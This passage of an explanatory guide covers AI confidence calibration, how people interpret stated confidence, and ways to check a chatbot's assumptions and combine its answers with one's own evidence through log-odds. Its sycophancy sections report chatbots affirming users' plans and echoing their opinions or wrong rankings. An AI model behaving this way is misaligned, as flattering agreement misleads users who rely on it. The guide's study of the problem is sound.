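| 90–100% | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% | 17.0 | 16.3 |

The last column adds up to 18.8 percentage points, an expected calibration error of 0.188. Nearly all of that error comes from the bottom row, because the model rated almost every answer above 90%. The same calculation gives about 0.10 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whose ratings varied more. Fable 5 was right on 89% of the answers it rated at 90% or more and on 65% of those it rated in the 80s. Sánchez's automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of how they were written, so the real gaps are probably smaller.

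A model's stated confidence can be unhelpful even when its expected calibration error is low. If a model is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence, its expected calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't help readers identify the wrong answers. The measured error also depends on how researchers group answers by stated confidence.

The most accurate model is not always the best calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them deliberately unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 83%, with an expected calibration error of 0.086. GPT-5 at its standard setting was right 77% of the time but had a lower calibration error, 0.067. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models in the test,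 had the highest, 0.344. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, had a calibration error of 0.053.

The largest gap between stated confidence and success in these studies comes from open problems in mathematics. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on conjectures in geometric analysis that the model chose and gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. Across the 87 conjectures in the main analysis, its forecasts averaged 62%, but it resolved only nine (10%). The expected calibration error was 0.513. The forecasts still scored 0.71 for discrimination, so they were a fair guide to which problems to try first.

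### What people take "85% confident" to mean

Even an accurate percentage helps only if the reader knows what it measures. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) examines this through interviews, a survey and an experiment, all conducted in the United States in spring and early summer 2025.

The eight people they interviewed, aged 16 to 29, all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what its confidence meant. Suppose a chatbot tells the man on warfarin not to take ibuprofen and adds "85% confident". The interviews suggest at least four readings:

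- The answer has an 85% chance of being right.
- About 85% of the statements in the answer are accurate.
- About 85% of the answer comes from the source it cites. The source could still be wrong.
- The chatbot has already checked the answer, so he doesn't need to phone the pharmacist.

Several people switched between these meanings during their interview. Only the first meaning is about how likely the advice is to be right. The last is the most dangerous, because people take the figure as a reason not to check, even though it means that 15 answers in 100 are wrong.

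In the survey of 1,000 adults who used AI at least monthly, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources.

In the experiment, 5,151 adults each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. It came with a label of high or low confidence, the same message in a speech bubble, a confidence figure of 85% or 30%, source icons alone, source icons with confident or doubtful wording, or nothing extra.

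Participants rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. They rated right answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63, a similar gap. The type of confidence indicator also had a small effect on trust, which was lowest for percentages.

Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer had been right. Trust no longer differed between the types of indicator, while the difference in trust between right and wrong answers became very large. This is to be expected, since a confidence label adds nothing once a person knows whether the answer was right. The label could still affect how much they trust the next answer, but the experiment did not test that because each person saw only one answer.

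Confident errors also reduced trust in the chatbot more than hesitant ones did. This may be partly because signs of high confidence had made people's first impressions more favourable, so their trust started higher. The effects were small, perhaps partly because the study measured opinions about a screenshot rather than reliance.

Stated confidence has a clearer effect when people have to act on advice. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, saw advice from a simulated AI labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the AI was confidently right or hesitantly wrong, but by only 2 points where it was confidently wrong or hesitantly right. People followed the label in both cases. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order,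 so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

### Whether people can learn to correct it

If an AI is always too confident, people could in principle learn to discount its stated confidence. Li and Steyvers (March 2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust* with 200 people online. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour an AI had picked as more numerous and how confident it was, to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and learned the answer immediately, earning a cent for each correct judgement.

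The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so looking harder didn't help. The AI was "right" in half the rounds, and its stated confidence was the only clue to whether it was right. Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the AI. The table shows the typical confidence of each version and how often participants judged it correctly.

| Version | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Accuracy, rounds 41–50 |
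|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to handle the overconfident and underconfident versions as well as the standard one. They at first accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers, but only 19% by the end. The reversed version, which was more confident when it was wrong, was much harder. Li and Steyvers classed 44% of the people who saw it as non-learners, because they were still right no more than 60% of the time in the last 20 rounds. In each of the other groups, fewer than 15% were non-learners.

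Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a formula in log-odds. If *c* is the confidence the AI states and *v* is the chance the person gives it of being right, then

ln(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × ln(*c* / (1 − *c*))

The term *b* is the person's baseline trust. It raises or lowers their estimate whatever the AI states, and it alone sets the estimate when the AI states 50%, because the log-odds of 50% are zero. The term *w* is their sensitivity to the AI's confidence. A person with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 adopts the AI's stated confidence as their own estimate, and a person with *w* = 0 ignores it. If *w* is negative, their estimate falls as the AI's stated confidence rises.

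Li and Steyvers estimated that participants started with an average *b* of 0.60 and *w* of 0.69. A participant with these values would give the AI a 65% chance of being right when it stated 50% confidence, and an 89% chance when it stated 90%.

Feedback changes both baseline trust and sensitivity. After each round, the prediction error is the outcome, 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, minus the person's estimate *v*. Baseline trust changes by this error times a learning rate. Sensitivity changes by the error times its own learning rate times the log-odds of the stated confidence.

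Suppose the overconfident AI states 90% and is wrong. The person expected 0.89 and got 0, so the error is −0.89. The learning rates estimated for that group after wrong answers were 0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity, so *b* falls from 0.60 to 0.19 and *w* from 0.69 to 0.59. The next time the AI states 90%, the person gives it an 82% chance of being right. By round 50, the group's average *b* had fallen to −1.9, while *w* had risen to almost 3. They had learned to trust the AI less overall but to pay more attention to differences in its confidence.

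With the reversed scale, learners had an average *w* of −2.15 by round 50, which means they were reading the scale backwards. Non-learners had a *w* of 0.01. They had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not learned that it was a bad one. The model matched 75% of participants' individual judgements, so it leaves some of their behaviour unexplained.

Conditions in the experiment were unusually good for learning. Participants got immediate feedback, and a perfect judge could have reached 97% accuracy from the AI's confidence alone. Few real chatbots give such a clear signal. Participants also couldn't form their own view about the dots, the way a pharmacist could about a drug interaction. The session took about nine minutes, and it is unknown whether the learning would last or carry over to another AI.

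### Correcting a known bias

A user can deliberately make the same kind of correction with the log of checked answers described earlier. They group the answers by stated confidence, then replace each stated figure with the share of answers in that group that were right. On Sánchez's document questions, a stated 98% from GPT-5.6 Sol would become about 81%.

If the groups are small, Li and Steyvers's formula can smooth the correction because it uses only two numbers for the whole scale. For the mathematics study's forecasts, setting *b* to −3.2 and *w* to 1.7 fits the results for the lowest group and for forecasts in the 80s. These values also give corrected figures for the other groups.

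| Average forecast | Resolved | Share resolved | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 2 of 42 | 5% | 5% |
| 62% | 1 of 19 | 5% | 9% |
| 72% | 3 of 17 | 18% | 17% |
| 83% | 3 of 8 | 38% | 36% |
| 90% | 0 of 1 | 0% | 63% |

The correction works well for the group at 72%, which wasn't used to choose the two numbers. But it is based on nine successes, and a single conjecture provides almost no evidence about forecasts of 90%. Testing the correction on new conjectures would be fairer.

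The method works here because higher forecasts went with more successes. It can't help if confidence carries no information. When Sánchez gave GPT-5.6 Sol only the documents it needed, the model rated all 123 of its answers at 90% or more and got 83% right. A user could mark every answer down to 83%, but this would only restate the model's overall accuracy, and they would need other evidence to find the wrong answers.

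People can correct their trust in an AI's stated confidence only if they learn whether the AI was right, and in everyday life they often don't find out. If a chatbot wrongly tells a man who takes warfarin, with 95% confidence, that ibuprofen is safe for him, he may take one pill and feel fine. He would then count the wrong answer as correct and trust the chatbot more the next time it states 95% confidence.

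A correction to the AI's stated confidence that works for one model or kind of question may fail for another, as the gap between trivia and open conjectures suggests. Rewording the request can shift the percentage the AI gives, so it helps to use the same wording each time.

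## Finding the assumptions built into a question and its answer

Even when a user corrects a chatbot's confidence well, that confidence applies only to the question as asked. An accurate answer can still mislead if the question or the answer rests on an assumption that isn't true of the user. *MedRedFlag*, a study of health questions (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin for diabetes. She has stubbed her toe, it has turned red, and she asks how to remove the splinter she thinks is in it. Good instructions for removing a splinter are the wrong answer, because foot infections can spread quickly in people with diabetes and a doctor should examine her at once. GPT-5 and Google's MedGemma both warned her about infection but still explained how to remove the splinter.

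Assumptions come from five main sources: a false premise in the question, facts the user left out, the user's own opinion, a measurable stand-in for what matters, and data from another population, place or time. Users can test for each, but every test misses some cases.

### False premises

Suppose the man on warfarin asks how many hours to leave between his warfarin and an ibuprofen. The assumption in his question, that a gap makes the combination safe, is false because warfarin's effect lasts for days. A chatbot could correctly tell him how many hours ibuprofen stays in the body and still put him in danger.

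Estimates of how often people ask questions based on false assumptions vary widely. Sambara and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare 33,090 questions on a Reddit medical forum with the replies from verified clinicians. In 1,103 cases (3.3%), the clinician corrected an assumption instead of answering the question as asked. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports a share of about a quarter on another Reddit forum, where people ask for simple explanations. False assumptions may be more common there because someone who asks why something happens has already assumed that it does.

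The signs of confidence described earlier are little help in detecting a question's false premise. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* tested whether five small models' confidence in their answers distinguished questions with false premises from sound ones. The AUROC scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Models differ greatly in how often they accept a false premise. BullshitBench, a test published by Arena, which compares AI models, consists of 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, clearly rejected 91% of them, compared with 48% for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro and 2% for GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably help. (Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three AI judges.)

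Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a stricter test, which presents each false premise to the model twice, once as a direct question and once as something the user takes for granted. The model passes only if it rejects the premise both times. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, gives a pass rate of 80% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The later models Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did better. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) found that no model fully corrected more than 30% of the false premises in 585 questions about cancer, although the questions were designed to trick models.

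The wording of a question also affects the answer. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) wrote five questions for each of about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. These ranged from a mild question, such as whether the Great Sphinx stands east of the Nile (it stands to the west), to a demand for a report confirming that it does. Across the five wordings, six models with reasoning switched on failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested in January 2026, did best.

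| Wording of the question | False claims rejected | True claims confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 84% | 80% |
| Tentative belief | 79% | 84% |
| Belief stated as accepted fact | 76% | 86% |
| Request for an article in support | 70% | 89% |
| Demand for a report in support | 59% | 91% |

Stronger wording made the model agree more with both true and false claims. The average of the two columns falls only from 82% to 80% over the first four rows, so most of the change is a shift towards agreement. Only the demand for a report, which lowers the average to 75%, made the model much worse at telling true claims from false ones.

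A user can therefore test a premise by asking about it in a separate, neutral question. The man on warfarin would ask whether leaving a gap makes ibuprofen safe for him. Neutral wording removes the pressure to agree but doesn't add to what the model knows. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed to reject 16% of false claims in neutral questions. It also confirmed fewer true claims when the wording was neutral, so a doubtful reply does not prove the premise false.

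People can restate only the premises they notice. Asking the chatbot to look for false assumptions may help, but small models are poor at it. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, one small model gave an average soundness score of 0.93 to sound questions and 0.84 to questions with false premises.

### Missing facts

A question can be free of mistakes and still leave out a fact that matters. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes this kind of omission from ambiguity. A careful reader can see from the wording that an ambiguous question has more than one meaning, whereas a question that lacks a fact has a clear meaning and no sign that anything is missing.

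Chatbots seldom ask for clarification, even about questions they can identify as ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions, more than half of them ambiguous. Some left out a time ("Who was the president?") and others a country. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked only to answer, even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. They asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

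This is dangerous in medical advice, for example. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) describes chatbots that told people their heartburn was probably harmless without knowing anything else about them.

A single missing fact can reverse the advice. Doctors have used a score called CHADS<sub>2</sub> to judge the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and to help decide who needs a blood thinner such as warfarin. The score gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for a past stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

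Suppose a woman of 70 with atrial fibrillation tells a chatbot that she has high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes. The chatbot gives her a score of 1 and tells her that she is below the high-risk threshold. The score is correct for what she said. But three years ago she lost the use of her arm for an hour, and a doctor called it a mini-stroke. She didn't mention it because she recovered. Her real score is 3, so the advice should be the opposite.

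Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Asking*, give a rule for spotting such cases. The lowest possible score, *S*<sub>min</sub>, is the score when every unknown item gets its fewest points, and the highest, *S*<sub>max</sub>, is the score when every unknown item gets its most. The available facts settle the question only if both scores fall on the same side of the threshold.

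| What the chatbot knows | *S*<sub>min</sub> | *S*<sub>max</sub> | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 70, high blood pressure, no heart failure or diabetes | 1 | 3 | Not settled |
| The same, and no past stroke or mini-stroke | 1 | 1 | Below the threshold |
| The same, and a past mini-stroke | 3 | 3 | High risk |
| Aged 80, heart failure, nothing else | 2 | 6 | High risk |

The last patient has told the chatbot less than the first, but her answer is settled because no missing fact could change it. Models can confuse whether an answer is settled with how much information they have. Watanabe and colleagues showed models pairs of patient cases and asked which one had a settled answer. With reasoning at its highest setting, GPT-5.5 chose wrongly 2% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 12.5%. When the researchers added a relevant fact to the unsettled case that still left it unsettled, the error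 rates rose to 5% and 23%. Without reasoning, both models did no better than guessing on these pairs. A long, detailed question may therefore make an incomplete case look complete.

The user can ask the chatbot which facts about them would change its answer, supply those facts, and see whether the answer changes. If they don't know a fact, they can ask for the answer both ways. If the answer is the same either way, the fact doesn't affect it.

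This test works best when somebody already knows which facts are relevant. Watanabe and colleagues gave the models the full scoring rules, but everyday questions seldom come with such a list. The test can't reveal a fact that neither the user nor the chatbot thinks of. It can also produce false alarms, since most of the models in Su and Cardie's study were worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones.

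### The user's own view

Users often include their own opinion in a question, and the chatbot may adapt its answer to fit that opinion, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision first with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with another person. The chatbot affirmed what they were planning in 87% of conversations, and the human advisers did so in 47%.

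The chatbot's advice also changed with its company. When Maier and colleagues put the decision to the model directly, it gave the charity the full £97 in 20 out of 20 tries. In conversation, the sums it suggested averaged about £37, almost the same as those the human advisers suggested. Splitting a prize has no right answer, so this was not an error, and people's donations did not differ measurably between the groups. But someone who hears their own view back from a chatbot has learned little about whether it is right. (This is a case of overlapping evidence, which the next section covers.)

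In *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested which wordings bring out sycophancy. They wrote 40 questions on debatable subjects and turned each into statements of varying certainty. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no sycophancy in response to the questions. The models showed much more in response to the statements, and more still when the user wrote "I believe" or "I am convinced". GPT-4o was the most sycophantic of the three.

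Rewriting a user's statement as a question before the model answered reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. This worked best when a separate model did the rewriting, so the answering model never saw the original statement. Users can get a similar effect by starting a new conversation and leaving their opinion out.

Softening the opinion is less dependable. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models, found that they agreed more when the user sounded unsure, which seems to conflict with Dubois and colleagues' result. The two studies used different wordings and measures, so the safest conclusion is that no tone is neutral. Even questions without an opinion can lean one way. The same 106 models looked resistant to sycophancy when compared against one opinion-free wording and balanced when compared against another.

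If the chatbot's answer changes when the user removes their opinion from the question, the user knows that the opinion influenced the answer, but not which answer is correct. If the answer stays the same, it may still contain the same mistake as the user's opinion.

### The survival-ranking experiment

Removing an opinion is harder in a long conversation, where the user's ideas have already shaped the discussion. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied this with 60 people who had an average age of 50 and little experience of chatbots. In each of four tasks, participants ranked items alone by their importance for surviving an imagined emergency, discussed them with GPT-4o, then gave a final ranking. GPT-4o did not have the experts' ranking.

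Koyuturk and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to one of two versions of a training session. Everyone did two tasks before the session and two after it. In both versions, people watched a video about AI that warned them about sycophancy. One group of 28 then watched a second video with five general tips on writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned to watch for agreement from the AI and for bias in their own thinking, and got five tips aimed at sycophancy, including leaving personal assumptions out of prompts and asking for criticism and evidence.

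The researchers scored how well the top six items in each ranking matched the experts' ranking, with 1 for a perfect match. The measure gives more weight to higher places. In its standard form, the item in place *i* has a weight of 1/log<sub>2</sub>(*i* + 1), so first place has a weight of 1 and sixth place has a weight of 0.36.

People whose first rankings scored 0.10 lower got advice that scored about 0.05 lower. First rankings contained an average of 2.2 items that the experts had not chosen, and the more of these a person listed, the more GPT-4o recommended. Final rankings scored about 0.09 lower when GPT-4o repeated all of a person's wrong items than when it repeated none.

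Koyuturk and colleagues think GPT-4o drew on the items already prominent in the conversation instead of offering better ones that nobody had mentioned. This could happen without any tendency to please, because words that appear in a conversation become more likely to appear in the reply. The researchers also could not assign people good or bad first rankings, so the result may instead reflect emergencies that were difficult for both the participants and GPT-4o. Rankings that GPT-4o produced alone would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

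After the sycophancy training, the odds that GPT-4o would put a wrong item in exactly the same place as the participant fell by about three quarters compared with the control group. The order in which it ranked shared wrong items also became less like the participant's. But the training had no measurable effect on the share of wrong items it repeated or on the accuracy of people's final rankings. The improvement may also be partly a return to normal, since the order of wrong items had matched more closely in the trained group than in the control group before the training.

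GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may repeat fewer errors. Still, the result suggests that asking for criticism helps little once a person has shared their own list. Someone who wants an independent ranking should ask for it before showing their own.

### Stand-in measures

Many answers rely on something easy to measure instead of what the user cares about. In Benk and Sokol's example, a hiker asked for the shortest path but needed to reach shelter safely.

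Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) documented the best-known case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. American hospitals used a commercial algorithm to select patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to find the people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs, so the algorithm predicted cost accurately for both groups.

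But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that automatically put patients forward for the programme, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that closing this gap would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the algorithm's developer to predict a mixture of health and cost, which cut the bias by 84%.

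Developers train chatbots partly on people's approval, which is an imperfect stand-in for good advice. Participants in Maier and colleagues' experiment rated ChatGPT-5.5's advice as better than the human advisers', but also as more sycophantic. People who felt that an adviser agreed with them, whether human or AI, found that adviser less manipulative. High ratings may therefore reflect agreement as well as good advice.

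The user can look for a stand-in by asking what was measured. If a chatbot names the best school in a town, the ranking may reflect exam results, which depend heavily on which pupils the school admits. If it says a drug works, the trial may have measured cholesterol rather than heart attacks. But the user can't tell from the name of a measure how far it departs from what matters, or for whom. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure this gap because they had records of both cost and illness for the same patients.

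### Data from another population, place or time

An answer can use the right measure but rely on data from people unlike the patient. Gage and colleagues introduced CHADS<sub>2</sub> in 2001 after testing it on 1,733 Americans aged 65 to 95, so it may fit a 45-year-old in Japan less well. The measure can also be out of date. European guidelines from 2024 use a newer score, CHA<sub>2</sub>DS<sub>2</sub>-VA, which gives an extra point for being 65 to 74. Even if the 70-year-old woman with high blood pressure had never had a mini-stroke, she would score 2 on the new scale instead of 1 on the old one. The guidelines recommend a blood thinner at 2, so the chatbot's advice would still have been out of date.

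Systems that learn from data have the same weakness. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of a widely used program that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer had built it on 2013 to 2015 records from three American health systems and reported that it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. Wong's team found that it did so 63% of the time at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Different patients may explain only part of the drop, because the developer and the researchers also defined sepsis differently.

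The origin of a chatbot's data is harder to trace. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2026. It describes the training data only broadly, as a mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Users who know the cutoff can expect gaps about recent events, but they can't assume that older facts are up to date, because the training data for a 2026 model also includes guidelines from 2001.

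Users can ask which country and year an answer applies to, and look for both on any page it cites. This would catch errors like the misapplied local rules that Full Fact found. When a chatbot answers without searching, however, its account of where a fact came from may be only a plausible guess. An answer based on information from another country or year may also still be right. The warning about ibuprofen and warfarin holds in every country, but packet sizes, brand names and rules for buying ibuprofen vary. The user still has to judge whether the difference matters to the question, which may require knowing the subject or asking someone who does.

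## Combining the AI's answer with one's own evidence

A user who has dealt with the assumptions in a question often still has evidence of their own about the answer. A pharmacist remembers similar cases, and a patient knows how he felt last week. To use this evidence together with an AI's answer, a person can take four steps:

1. Write down their own answer, and how likely it is to be right, before seeing the AI's.
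2. Estimate how likely the AI is to be right, from its record on similar questions and its corrected confidence.
3. Ask how much of the AI's evidence they already have.
4. Combine the two estimates, giving less weight to evidence that both share.

The arithmetic is simplest when the person and the AI share no evidence.

### Adding log-odds

Suppose a birdwatcher sees a small bird that is either a chiffchaff or a willow warbler, two species that look almost identical and are equally common in this wood. Chiffchaffs usually have darker legs, and she thinks she saw dark legs, so she is 70% sure it is a chiffchaff. An app that has recorded the song but has no picture gives willow warbler an 85% chance. Her log of the app's past answers shows that it is right about 85% of the time when it gives this figure.

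The log-odds from independent pieces of evidence add together. If evidence for the willow warbler counts as positive, the app's 85% contributes ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73, and her own view contributes ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.85. The sum is 0.89, which corresponds to odds of about 2.4 to 1, or 71%. She should conclude that the bird is probably a willow warbler, but with less confidence than the app's answer alone would justify.

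If she had been 70% sure of the willow warbler, the sum would have been 2.58, or 93%. Averaging the two percentages would have given 78%, which is too low because two independent reasons for the same answer should leave her more confident than either alone.

"Independent" here means that, whichever species the bird is, a misleading view of its legs doesn't make a misleading recording any more likely. Bad weather could spoil both, and then they wouldn't be independent.

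The sum also assumes that the two answers were equally likely at the start. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical case in which they were not. Suppose one patient in 100 has a disease, and a doctor treats only when its probability reaches 50%. Her examination multiplies the odds of disease by 20, which raises the probability from 1% to 17%. On its own, the result from an AI that sees only the laboratory tests would raise it by the same amount. Neither result alone justifies treatment, but together they multiply the odds by 400, which raises the probability to 80%.

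Adding the log-odds of the two 17% estimates would give the wrong answer, 4%, because each estimate already includes the disease's rarity and the sum would count it twice. The starting log-odds therefore have to come off once:

combined log-odds = own log-odds + AI's log-odds − starting log-odds

With even starting odds, the last term is zero and the simple sum is correct.

The case also shows why an AI's accuracy alone is a poor guide to its value as an adviser. This AI would never change a treatment decision by itself, but it does when the doctor combines its answer with her own evidence. Amin and colleagues call the relevant quantity the *marginal value* of the AI's information. It is the value of both sets of evidence together minus the value of the person's evidence alone, assuming the person makes the best possible use of the evidence in both cases.

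When a question has more than two possible answers, the person can multiply her own probability for each answer by the AI's, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. If she gives three species 50%, 30% and 20%, and the app gives them 20%, 60% and 20%, the combined figures are 31%, 56% and 13%. This again assumes that her evidence and the app's are independent and that all the answers were equally likely at the start.

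### Recording one's own estimate first

After someone has read the AI's answer, their own estimate is no longer independent of it. If a person was 60% sure and became 80% sure after reading that the AI agreed, the 80% already includes the AI's answer. Adding the AI's log-odds to the log-odds of that 80% would count the answer twice.

Reading advice can also raise people's confidence in themselves. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) randomly assigned 300 people who were planning events, such as a camping trip or a staff retreat, to see AI advice or not. Those who saw it became more confident both in the AI and in their own planning.

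People's greater confidence did not show that they had checked the advice carefully. In an earlier experiment with 200 people, Colombatto and colleagues removed an important step from each plan in advice that GPT-4 had written in early 2024. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but often left out the same step. Neither experiment tested whether writing down an estimate before seeing the advice prevents the rise in confidence, but doing so does preserve a figure that the advice can't have influenced.

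Users may also need to correct the probability they give their own answer. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, students were right on only 55% of the answers they rated at 90% or more, so the log-odds for those answers were about 0.2 rather than the 2.2 that 90% implies. Users can add a column to their log of checked answers for how often their own first answer was right.

### Evidence that both already have

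The birdwatcher and her app used different evidence, but people and AI systems often draw on the same facts. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of how much this overlap matters.

In the model, evidence consists of *cues*, such as the colour of a bird's legs or a principle of physics. Each cue points towards one of two answers, with varying strength and sometimes wrongly. The person's log-odds are the sum of the log-odds of her cues, and the AI's are calculated the same way from its own cues. *Overlap*, written λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If the AI has eight cues and she has four of them, the overlap is 0.5. *Capability* is the total strength of the person's or the AI's cues, and it determines how often each would be right alone.

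If the person and the AI are equally capable, the best rule is to multiply each one's log-odds by 1/(1 + λ) before adding them. Both count in full when there is no overlap (λ = 0), and each counts for half when the overlap is complete (λ = 1), so two identical opinions count as one. The table shows the result when both are 80% sure of the same answer, and when the person is 70% sure of one answer and the AI is 85% sure of the other.

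| Overlap | Weight on each | Both 80% sure of the same answer | 70% for one answer, 85% for the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 94% | 71% for the AI's answer |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 90% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 86% | 64% |
| 0.75 | 0.57 | 83% | 62% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 80% | Cannot happen |

The last case can't happen in the model because two equally capable advisers with complete overlap have the same cues and read them correctly. In real life, such a disagreement shows that at least one of them has misread the evidence, which is a reason to look at the evidence again instead of calculating a combined answer.

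The rule discounts everything because the person sees only the AI's total and doesn't know which way the shared cues pointed. If she knows that, she can do better by adding the two totals and subtracting the shared cues once. Asking an AI for its reasons can help her identify the shared cues, although a chatbot's account may be incomplete or wrong.

Nobody can measure overlap exactly for a single question, but Kong and colleagues derive a useful starting point. Suppose there are *N* relevant cues, the person has *n* of them, and the AI has a random selection. Each of the AI's cues has an *n*/*N* chance of being one the person already has, so the expected overlap is *n*/*N*, however many cues the AI has. The more someone knows about a subject, the more overlap they should expect. An AI's training data is not a random selection, so this is only a rough guide.

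A person can improve on the AI's answer by checking which of their own reasons the AI didn't have. It has whatever facts they typed into the question, and probably anything in standard textbooks, but it lacks what they saw, heard or felt and did not mention. A pharmacist and a chatbot may therefore share most of their evidence about how two drugs interact, but hardly any about how a particular customer looked that morning.

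Conversation can also create overlap, because a chatbot may simply repeat the user's own opinion. That part of its answer adds nothing, and two 80% judgements are still worth only 80%. This is another reason to keep one's own estimate out of the question. (Several AI systems can share evidence and errors in the same way.)

### How a better AI can make a person less accurate

*Correlation neglect* means treating sources that share evidence or errors as if they were independent. A person advised by an AI does this by adding the AI's log-odds to their own in full, however much their evidence or errors overlap. The obvious result is overconfidence. For example, if two people who use the same evidence are each right 80% of the time, neglecting the correlation would lead them to think that, when they agree, they are 94% likely to be right.

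Correlation neglect can also lead to more wrong answers. Suppose a person has ten equally informative cues and is right 76% of the time alone. She consults an AI whose cues are all among her ten, and she adds its log-odds to hers in full. Kong and colleagues' formula gives these results:

| Cues the AI has | AI's accuracy alone | Person's accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 76.0% |
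| 1 | 58.8% | 75.2% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 74.8% |
| 6 | 70.8% | 75.1% |
| 10 | 76.0% | 76.0% |

Her answers get worse as the AI improves from having one cue to having three. Those three cues count twice, so they can outweigh the other seven when they are misleading. When the AI has all ten, every cue counts twice, which restores the normal balance between them. She then gives the same answers as she would have given alone, but with too much confidence.

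The loss is at most about one percentage point in this example, and it occurs only when the AI's evidence largely overlaps with hers. When one tenth of the AI's evidence is new to her, the AI starts to help once its own accuracy reaches about 74%, which is slightly lower than hers. When at least half of its evidence is new, even a weak AI helps her.

These thresholds assume that she gives the AI's log-odds full weight. Kong and colleagues use β for the fraction of the rational weight that a person gives the AI's evidence. They call it "trust", although it describes reliance. If the person neglects overlap, a weak AI does harm when the overlap exceeds 1 − β/2. This threshold is 0.5 at full weight and 0.75 at half weight. Someone who doesn't correct for overlap may therefore do better by giving a weak AI less weight than its accuracy warrants.

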